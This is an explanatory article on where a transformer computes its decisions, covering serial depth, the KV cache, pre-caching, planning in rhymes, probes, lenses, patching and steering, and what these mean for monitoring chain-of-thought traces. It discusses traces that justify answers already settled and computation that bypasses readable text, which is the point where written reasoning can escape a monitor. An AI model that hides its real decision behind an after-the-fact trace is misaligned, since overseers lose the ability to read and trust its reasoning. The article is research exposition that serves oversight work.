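# Where in the sequence a language model's decision is computed, and what that means for monitoring its written reasoning

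## How a transformer carries information from one position to the next

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary, often with more than 100,000 entries. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software around it picks one entry at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Nearly all leading models use a network design called the transformer.

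Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought (CoT) or a trace, and they call a model a reasoning model if it has been trained to reason at length this way before it acts or answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that traces interest people who oversee AI systems because training mostly rewards the final answer and leaves the trace alone. A trace may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. A monitor is an automated system that reads the trace and flags suspicious content. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers and testers typically have one frontier AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text. AISI's *Technical primer*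 (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it works as intended.

Suppose a reasoning model receives a multiple-choice question, writes 500 words of reasoning and then writes "B". It may have worked out "B" at the very end, from the reasoning it had just written, or around the 200th word, with the rest as elaboration. It may also have done so over the last words of the question, in which case the written reasoning could be a justification for a choice already made. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked at which position the computation behind the answer to a maths problem takes place. The transformer's design rules out many possibilities but does not determine the position.

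### The grid of layers and positions

A transformer treats text as a row of positions, with one token in each. It converts each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vector up through a stack of layers. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, has 61 layers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. The hidden states form a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A forward pass is a single run through all the layers, ending in a prediction of the next token.

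Each layer reads and then computes, as Wu and colleagues put it. The reading is attention. From every state in the layer below, the network derives a query, a key and a value, which are smaller vectors. It compares the query at position *t* with the keys at positions 1 to *t*, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights. A feed-forward network then does the computing, at each position separately. If h(l, t) is the state at layer l and position t, then

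h(l, t) = F( h(l−1, 1), h(l−1, 2), …, h(l−1, t) )

where F stands for everything layer l does and h(0, t) is the vector for the token itself. The list in the brackets stops at t, because attention in these models is causal: no state depends on a token to its right. And every item in the list comes from layer l−1, one row down.

Later tokens cannot alter earlier states, so the keys and values at a position stay the same however long the text grows. The software therefore stores them in the KV cache and computes one new column of the grid for each new token. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that this process can be described as a recurrent network whose memory gains a new entry at every layer with every token. The cache only saves time, and they noted that the description holds equally if the software recomputes everything instead. Either way,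 the results computed over the question remain available to the column that produces "B" 500 words later.

### How long a chain of steps can get

If each layer counts as one step, a state at layer k takes k sequential steps to compute, because it depends only on states at layer k − 1, and layer 0 is just the input tokens. A state at the top layer therefore takes L steps, where L is the number of layers, at every position, even in a prompt of a million tokens. More positions allow more work in parallel, and theorists have proved how much this helps even when the extra tokens mean nothing. But the bottom layer at one position cannot use the top-layer results from another.

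Generating tokens lengthens the chain of sequential steps. The token produced at the top of one column is the input at the bottom of the next, so h(0, t+1) depends on h(L, t), and each new column adds L steps. Once the model has written T tokens and taken them back in, the chain can be up to L × (T + 1) steps long, or about L × T.

In a grid of 3 layers and 5 positions, if the user supplies all five tokens, the longest path to the top of position 5 has three steps. One such path goes from the token at position 1 to layer 1 at position 2, then to layer 2 at position 4, then to layer 3 at position 5. Going straight up the fifth column also takes three steps. If the user supplies only the first token and the model writes the other four, the longest path has fifteen steps. It goes up through the three layers at position 1, which produce the token at position 2, then up through the three layers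 there, and so on to the top of position 5. The table gives the length of the longest path that ends in each cell.

| | All tokens from the user, any position | Model writes tokens 2–5: position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |

For a model with 61 layers and a trace of 500 words (roughly 650 tokens), the corresponding numbers are 61 and about 40,000.

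Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe the states in the cache as "depth-frozen". In the small grid, if a partial result first appears at layer 2 of position 2, layer 3 can read it at positions 3, 4 and 5, but lower layers cannot. That leaves one step of processing, no matter how many positions follow. If the problem needs more steps, the model has to write the result down or compute it again in a lower layer.

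*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures serial computation more precisely than a count of layers does. It counts elementary operations on at most two numbers, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because they can be added in pairs, then the sums added in pairs, and so on. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of such operations that does not pass through something a person can interpret, such as a written token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the paper calculates an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. The bound grows with the length of the text because attention sums over positions, but doubling the length adds only 20 steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026)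 applies a similar measure to many open models. It finds that depth mostly followed the number of layers and had grown slowly over recent years, and that no open model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000.

For some problems, even a very wide network probably can't make up for being shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions under uncertainty. An ordinary program can solve this problem in reasonable time, but under conjectures that most complexity theorists believe, circuits of low depth and reasonable size cannot solve it.

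This bound applies to the standard transformer, and some newer designs loosen it. In a recurrent layer, the state at one position depends on the same layer's state at the previous position, so each move to the right adds a step. The general bound then grows with L + T, whereas with attention it grows only with L times a logarithm. Such layers are already in use. *Minima-KV* (2026), a paper on cache compression, lists 48 of them among the 64 layers of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, and Sheffield and colleagues found unusually high depth per layer in Kimi-K3, which has the same type of layer. Looped models, which run the same layers several times per token, in effect raise L. OpenAI's Astra is reportedly looped, though the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as Hashim (2026) reported in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about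 it?*. Wang and colleagues built a transformer that feeds the top hidden state back to the bottom of the stack along with the token. Its longest chain is still about L times T, as in ordinary generation, but the chain no longer has to go through text.

### What a written token passes on

In a standard transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written token. When the software picks "therefore" from a vocabulary of 150,000 entries, the token gives the next position only the identity of that entry. That is at most log₂ 150,000, or about 17 bits. It doesn't include how close the runner-up came or what made "therefore" likely.

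A hidden state is far larger. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) sets about 15 bits for a token against 40,960 for a single state of 2,560 numbers, a ratio of roughly 2,700. The KV cache is larger again, because it covers many layers. The storage per token is

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for key and value, and "heads" are the parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. For Qwen3.6-27B, whose cache covers only its 16 full attention layers, that gives 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes. Zhao and colleagues report about 70 kilobytes for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache, and 516 for LLaMA-3.1 405B, which does so much less. Even 70 kilobytes is some 30,000 times the 17 bits of the token. These are capacities, however, and the useful content may be much smaller. Oren and colleagues could discard up to seven eighths of the cached positions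 on some tasks and lose almost nothing.

In one sense, the cache adds no information to the tokens. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that the tokens fully determine the keys and values, so one could delete the cache and rebuild it exactly. They conclude that the tokens are the only carrier of state from one step to the next. They compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds, and can add one word to the board each time. The conclusion is correct about information, but the analogy is misleading about computation, because the person starts every ten seconds with nothing done, whereas a new column in the grid can use the results of all the earlier columns. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, for example, but someone who is also given 89 and 97 doesn't have to work them out. The cache likewise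 holds intermediate results that follow from the text but that nobody sees by reading it.

A computation that passes through the text isn't necessarily readable, either. Levy and colleagues imagine a process that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), writes each one down with ten added, and subtracts the ten when it reads the number back. Every step depends on the written sequence, but a reader who took it at face value would get every number wrong. Korbak and colleagues concede this. The serial depth argument establishes that, on tasks with enough dependent steps, the trace contains information that the model uses. The claim that people can understand this information is a separate, empirical one, and it rests on models having learned from human text to use words roughly as people do. Sheffield and colleagues build this assumption into their measure, which counts a token as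 interpretable if it got its meaning from this early training on human text, even if later training has garbled the trace.

### Decodable, settled, written

The question about "B" now splits into three. An answer is *decodable* at a position if some method can recover it from a hidden state there, even if the model doesn't use it. The method is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. An answer is *settled* at a point in the text if further reasoning would rarely change it. It is *written* where its token appears. In the example, a probe might predict "B" from the last token of the question, the answer might be settled at the 200th word, and the letter appears after the 500th.

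That order is not guaranteed. A probe may detect that a model leans towards "B" early on, before the model checks its work and switches to "C". The model may also write "so the answer is A", then find a mistake and continue, in which case it has written an answer it never settled on. A probe may miss a settled answer if the probe is too simple. Sometimes no earlier state contains the answer, because it depends on the random choice of token. If the probabilities at the end of the trace are 60% for "A" and 40% for "B", random sampling determines the answer, and even a perfect probe of the hidden states could only have recovered those probabilities.

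Serial depth constrains some of these cases. If the correct answer takes more dependent steps than one forward pass allows, the states at the question's tokens cannot hold it except as a guess, and a probe that finds it there must be doing part of the computation itself. If fewer steps are enough, the architecture allows the answer to form at the question's tokens, in the middle layers, and stay in the cache until the last position copies it out, regardless of what the 500 words in between contain. Many of the choices that matter for monitoring may need few steps. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and deciding to refuse a request or call a tool may take very little.

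## Why models compute things before they are needed

A transformer's design lets later positions use results from earlier ones, but whether a model computes anything in advance depends on its training. During training, the model reads existing text and predicts the next token at every position. The loss at a position is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The training software adds up the losses over all positions, works out how a small change in each weight would change the total, and adjusts the weights to bring the total down.

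### How a later loss changes an earlier computation

The model uses the same weights, θ, at every position. To separate the positions, Wu and colleagues imagine that each has its own copy of the weights, θ₁ to θₙ, and set the copies equal again at the end. Attention only looks left, so ℓⱼ depends on the copies θ₁ to θⱼ and on none after that. By the chain rule, the gradient of the total loss is a sum over all pairs of positions in which i comes no later than j:

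∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

For a text of three positions, that makes six terms.

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at position 1 | ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ | **∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁** | **∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁** |
| Weights at position 2 | 0 | ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ | **∂ℓ₃/∂θ₂** |
| Weights at position 3 | 0 | 0 | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃ |

The diagonal terms train each position to predict its own next token. The off-diagonal terms, in bold, train earlier positions to help later ones. For example, ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ measures how the loss at position 3 would change if position 1 had computed something slightly different. This term can be nonzero because attention links the two positions. So next-token training also rewards computation that doesn't help predict the next token, as long as it lowers the loss at later positions.

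This doesn't prove that models do such work, because information could also reach later positions as a by-product. Wu and colleagues use the term "pre-caching" for when the model computes something at one position that doesn't help there but will help later. They use "breadcrumbs" for when the features that are best for the current prediction also happen to be useful later. For example, working out that a text is in French helps a model predict the next word and later ones, so it would do this even if training didn't reward preparing for later words.

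To measure the difference, Wu and colleagues trained models without the off-diagonal terms, a method they call myopic training. Each position still reads the hidden states to its left, but the training software treats those states as fixed numbers, so a later loss cannot change how the model computes them. A myopic model can still use breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching. Its extra loss over an ordinary model, called the myopia gap, therefore estimates how much pre-caching helps. They also proved that myopic training reaches weights that are optimal for the present position given a fixed past, but the proof relies on assumptions, such as a convex loss, that real networks don't satisfy.

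The first test used an artificial task where preparation should help. At each position, the model receives a random number x and the result of a biased coin toss. Usually it only has to repeat x, but with probability p it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A two-layer transformer can do this easily if its first layer computes sin(10x) at every position, even though the result isn't useful yet, and its second layer adds the ten results. Without preparation, the second layer has to compute a function of ten variables at once.

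The ordinary models learned to compute the sines before they were needed. Their error, scaled by p, was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26. Ordinary training worked even at p = 0.01, where there is a 90% chance that no later position will use a given sine. Linear probes found sin(10x) in the first layer at the position where x arrived. The probes couldn't have computed the sine themselves, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship.

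The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could see only the current token. Measured by loss, the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of context without any incentive to prepare for later tokens. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next token, but fell behind as the text grew longer. In another test, they trained a model to predict only the next token while it read the past states of a frozen ordinary model. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so ordinary training had sacrificed little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

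The gap widened steadily with model size in the Pythia family of open research models, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest size Wu and colleagues tested. Even that is small by current standards. The experiments also used passages of only 64 tokens, so they can't show whether models prepare over the hundreds of tokens in a reasoning trace. The Pythia models had ordinary training before the myopic phase, which may have left some pre-caching in place and made the gap look smaller than it is. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be easier to interpret, because everything they compute serves to predict the next token.

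### What earlier positions hold in ordinary text

A later position often relies on results from particular earlier ones. The first detailed evidence for this came from factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They ran each prompt normally, then again with random noise added to the vectors for the name, which usually stopped the model from predicting the right answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the normal run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 over the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward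 networks, and little from attention.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what a model stores at the last token of a name. They converted the hidden state there directly into vocabulary entries and took the top fifty. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top entries also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, far more than at other positions. For the vectors of the name's tokens before any processing, the share was at most 19% in GPT-2 XL and 29% in the larger GPT-J.

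The final position then retrieves the relevant fact. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, and their information arrived in earlier layers. So in "Beats Music is owned by", the final position first receives the information that the sentence is about ownership and then retrieves the owner from the facts at "Music". The model gathered those facts at a position before "is owned by", so it had no information about which one would be needed.

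Newer models vary in how they do this. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward networks in GPT-type models, but found that models based on Alibaba's Qwen family rely more on attention. The position seems more stable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found an early site at the last token of the name in four models that fill in masked tokens and don't write strictly from left to right. If the same site appears in models whose attention runs in both directions, it can't be fully explained by Geva and colleagues' observation that, in a left-to-right model, attention can reach the whole name only from its last token.

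Models also collect summaries on words with little meaning of their own. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) found that when a prompt contains worked examples, such as film reviews each followed by "positive" or "negative", the label words gather information about the examples in the lower layers, and the upper layers use it to make the prediction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) identified a direction in the hidden states that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Removing this direction everywhere reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews by 76%, and removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss.

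Some models depend on punctuation much more than others. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 could still answer questions when the experimenters set the hidden states in its later layters to zero at almost every token except full stops and question marks. When they zeroed only those two kinds of token, performance collapsed. The same tests gave much weaker results on DeepSeek and Gemma models, where punctuation was sufficient in only a few layers. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that, in three other model families, the preceding text is easiest to reconstruct from the hidden states at punctuation and words like "the", and hardest from those at nouns. Unlike the zeroing and removal experiments, this result doesn't show whether the model uses the information in those states.

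None of this distinguishes pre-caching from breadcrumbs. The mood of a review, for example, probably helps predict both the word after the comma and the final verdict. The distinction may not matter much for monitoring, because either way the summary is available to later positions and doesn't appear in the text.

### Planning a word before writing it

Facts and summaries describe text that has already appeared, whereas planning would require the model to represent text it has not yet written. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for such a representation in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They took the hidden state at the last word of "Madison Square Garden is located in" and transplanted it into an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about". If the state contains more than the next token, the model should continue with "New York City". When they replaced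 the fixed prompt with a trained one, they recovered the token after the next one in more than 48% of cases.

The method supplies the tokens in between, so it can use "New" to help predict "York". A simple model that guesses each token from the one before it got 20.1%. Pal and colleagues also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which makes the task easier. Accuracy was 95% where GPT-J was over 90% confident of its next token and 26% where it was under 30% confident, so much of the result may come from fixed phrases. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict tokens from earlier hidden states in three open models. On general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

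Correctly predicting a model's later words doesn't show that the model planned them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead but has nothing to plan. They set two conditions for planning. The model's representation of a future word must cause it to write that word later, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that fits the word, which they call backward planning. Suppose a model already represents "Austin" while it reads "The capital of Texas". That representation may well cause it to write "Austin" later, but the model didn't need it to write "is" in between, so the second condition fails.

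Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses "a" and "an". A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. All the Qwen-3 models tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, handled "a" well, but only the largest reliably produced "an", and the two smallest never did. Inside the models, they found features for the coming word, and switching these off made "an" less likely. Where the models had failed to produce "an", multiplying the features by five made it much more likely.

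When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, the "accountant" feature had a smaller effect on "an", so most of the effect passes through further processing. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the feature raises "an" directly because the two often occur together. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but Hanna and Ameisen replied that the same thing happens with "there is 1", which is harder to believe is a single unit.

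Poetry requires planning over a longer distance. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) explains that a model can end a line on a rhyme either by choosing the word when it gets there or by picking a candidate first and writing towards it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku does the second. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

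The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that re-describes a model's internal activity as a large set of features, in this case 30 million. Ideally, each feature represents one concept and only a few are active at a time. They traced "rabbit" back through these features to the newline between the two lines, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before Haiku had written any of the second line.

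They then intervened on those features. With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line no longer contained the comparison that had led up to "rabbit", so the planned word had also affected the words before it. They also suppressed the features for both candidate words and injected a "green" feature from another poem, trying one token at a time. This changed the predicted last word only when they did it at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed those features in the other poems or Haiku doesn't always plan.

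### Replications in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat this experiment on Haiku, because both the model and the transcoder are proprietary. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *What's the plan?*, which covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the average hidden state for lines with one rhyme from the average for lines with another, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result to the hidden state at a single token. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

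Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. On its own, this is weak evidence of a plan, because steering "wing" towards "-ight" in the lower layers may have much the same effect as typing "night" in the prompt, and the model could still look for a rhyme only when it needs one. Maar and colleagues found better evidence by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then letting the model fill in that word. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line had already made that rhyme more likely. The rates were similar for the new rhyme in steered lines. The models also passed a version of the "a" and "an" test, in which steering at a question mark changed both the answer and the article before it.

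Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets. Qwen-3 writes most of the second line without much attention to the rhyme. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. In the larger models, steering changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the steered model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original second line as from the one it had written under steering, so the new wording had not made the rhyme easier to reach. This test is stricter than the one Maar and colleagues used, but it could miss weak planning because the steering pushes towards the new rhyme in both cases. Hanna and Ameisen did find some features used to plan short phrases such as "in the night", with more of them in larger models.

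Most open models don't seem to use the newline as Haiku does. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a clear effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui replaced the whole hidden state at the newline with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of lines, though the uncertainty is large (48 to 78%) because they used only five pairs of prompts. Around layer 30, the influence moved from the last word of the first line to the newline, and five attention heads carried most of it. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement did almost nothing. Probes could still read the coming rhyme from the newline in those two models, but the models used information from somewhere else to produce it.

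Jacopin tested four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign of a plan at the newline. With prompts that ended just before the rhyming word, steering worked almost only at the final token. Random features also had their greatest effect there, so the position where steering works best isn't necessarily where the model makes its choice. When Jacopin injected a word at the newline and let the model write the whole line, the line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin searched for features by the words they make the model write, which could miss a plan stored in some other form. But replacing the entire hidden state at the newline, which doesn't depend on the transcoder, changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without intervention. Jacopin treats these results as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not a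 refutation of it.

Size is clearly part of the explanation, but not all of it, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma uses the newline and a 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't. Training may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary training, the text supplies the correct next token even after the model predicts the wrong one, so failing to plan does little harm. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output, mistakes included, which may favor planning more strongly. Reasoning models go through a lot of reinforcement learning, but none of these experiments measured its effect on planning.

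### Prepared words and settled decisions

A rhyme is easy to prepare because once the first line ends in "grab it", the prompt has fixed the sound of the next ending, and the model only has to carry that sound forward. The choice of word is still open, and at the newline Haiku had features active for two candidates. We could call "rabbit" settled at that point only if we knew that Haiku ends the line with it nearly every time it writes the line again. Fact recall is even further from a decision. The model's internal states at "Iron Man" make many facts available, and the rest of the sentence determines which of them, if any, the model uses.

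The planning distances in these studies are also short compared with a reasoning trace, which may run to thousands of tokens. In the couplets that Ma and Rui used, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline, and Hanna and Ameisen found planning over several tokens rare even in their largest model.

Maar and colleagues do see a link to written reasoning. When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often write an argument that ends in that answer, and they infer that the model must have had the answer before it wrote the argument. This is plausible when the prompt supplies the answer, much as the first line of a couplet supplies the rhyme. But evidence from rhymes and recalled facts can't show how early a model settles a choice that the prompt leaves open, such as whether to refuse a request.

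## How researchers locate a decision, and how a probe can mislead

To find out when a model makes a choice that the prompt leaves open, researchers can read its hidden states, interrupt it partway through the trace, or change its hidden states and see what happens to the output. These methods support different claims.

### Probes

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, save the hidden state at one layer and position from each run, and label it with whatever they want to predict, such as the model's final answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use one of the simplest kinds, on questions with two possible answers. They take the state at the last token before the trace and compute

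w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

where μ(yes) is the average state over the training questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", and μ(no) is the average over those it answered with "no". For a new question with state x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w. A higher score predicts "yes".

Researchers usually report the quality of such scores as an AUC, short for area under the curve. As *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) explains, this is how often a positive case gets a higher score than a negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two "yes" questions score 0.8 and 0.3, and two "no" questions score 0.5 and 0.1, the "yes" question has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A probe can't raise its AUC by always predicting the more common answer, though it can raise its accuracy that way. If 90% of answers are "yes", a probe that does this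 has an accuracy of 90% but an AUC of 0.5.

Many probes use logistic regression, which learns its weights directly from the labels, and some are small neural networks that combine many positions. More powerful probes can find more, but *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model saw a benchmark in training, points out that a powerful enough probe can recover anything computable from the input. It also warns that a linear probe finding nothing doesn't show that the property is absent, since it may be there in a nonlinear form, or at another layer or position.

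### Lenses

A lens turns a hidden state into words without any labelled examples. After its last layer, the model multiplies its final state by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every vocabulary entry. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a state from a lower layer, as if the model had stopped there. Geva and colleagues used a similar conversion to find "Marvel" in the hidden state at the last token of "Iron Man".

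The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes words in the same way, and in lower layers it often produces gibberish. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. They calculated how a small change to the state at layer l and position t would change the top-layer state at that position and at every later one. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gave them one matrix per layer:

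J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies a state by this matrix before the usual conversion:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(l) h ) )

Here norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Without J(l), the formula gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens lists words that a state tends to make the model write now or later. It covers only single-token words. Gurnee and colleagues also found its output mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers.

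The choice of lens can change the conclusion. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's name, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the right state among its top five words from layer 7 onward. The logit lens did so only from layer 22, so a researcher using it alone would have placed the step from city to state 15 layers too late.

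### Forced answering

Forced answering needs no access to hidden states. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) split a trace into sentences and cut it off after each one. After each cut, they add the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, then a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and let the model complete it. A trace of n sentences gives n + 1 answers, including one with no reasoning.

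They also compare the probability of the model's top choice with a threshold set halfway between that probability with no trace and with the full trace. Below the threshold, they count the model as having no guess. Above it, they count the top choice as a final guess if it matches the answer after the full trace, and as a mid-guess if it doesn't.

Cutting off the trace and adding "the final answer is" shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, but not where it computed the answer. The model runs another forward pass for each token of the added phrase, with access to the whole KV cache. If the earlier states contain the information needed for the answer, the model may combine it only when it reaches the added phrase. A forced answer that matches the final answer early in the trace also doesn't prove that the answer was settled, because the comparison uses only one possible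 continuation of the trace.

### Patching and cache transplants

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the model continue. If the second run's output changes to match the first's, the copied state contained something that the rest of the network uses. Zahedi and colleagues did this with the question about Dallas and the same question about Oakland. Copying the state at the city's name changed the answer at layers up to 24, but had no effect from layer 25 onward. Copying the state at the last token of the prompt had no effect up to layer 24, but changed the answer from layer 25 onward. So the information that determines the answer moves from the city's name to the last token at around layer 25.

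A KV-cache transplant copies the cache for a whole stretch of text, at every layer. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study how models report the source of their answers. The model reads a one-sentence document, answers a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then reports whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. It answers "Paris" whether the document states the capital or describes snow on the hills, but it reports "context" in the first case and "knowledge" in the second.

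After the model had answered, Afendulev and colleagues replaced the cache for the question and answer with the cache from the other run. The tokens in that stretch were identical in both runs, and they left the document in place. In all four models, every report switched to match the other run. Transplants between runs of the same kind changed nothing, and neither did replacing or deleting the document after the answer. So the report depended on what the model had computed while answering, which the words of the question and answer don't reveal. The experiment doesn't show whether the transplanted cache records which source the model used or only that the document contained the answer. It also covers only the runs, a large majority, in which the model had originally given the expected answer and report.

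Patching often has only a partial effect. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) copied the cache for meaningless filler tokens from one arithmetic question (the donor) to another. This moved the donor's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, but the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases.

### Steering

Steering works for answers as it did for rhymes, by adding a vector to the hidden states. Cox and colleagues use the probe's own direction and add it at every token the model writes:

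x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". A big enough push in any direction can wreck the model's reasoning, and random guessing on a two-way question changes half of the answers. The experiment therefore compares w with random vectors of the same length at right angles to it. As the strength increased, the random vectors also changed answers, at a rate that generally levelled off near 50%.

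Even when steering works better than random vectors, it may act on something other than the decision. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied whether small models admit that they don't know a fact or make up an answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found three directions for refusal, 50 to 81 degrees apart. Steering along any of them made most invented answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of these became complete refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without directly changing any hidden state, produced complete refusals at the same rate. Steering may therefore have worked by changing the first few words, which then shaped the rest of the text.

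### Decodable, used, settled

Researchers make several claims with these instruments, and each needs its own controls. The weakest is that an answer is decodable. A stronger claim is that the model uses the decoded information. Saying that the answer is settled means that nothing the model might still write would change it.

To show that a decision is decodable, researchers first have to test the probe on whole questions it wasn't trained on. States from the same trace resemble each other, so a probe trained on some tokens of a trace and tested on others may only be detecting which trace the tokens came from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions into five groups and testing each group with a probe trained on the other four. A bad split can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced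 Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used near-identical pairs of examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and accuracy at one layer was 24%, well below chance. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 56%.

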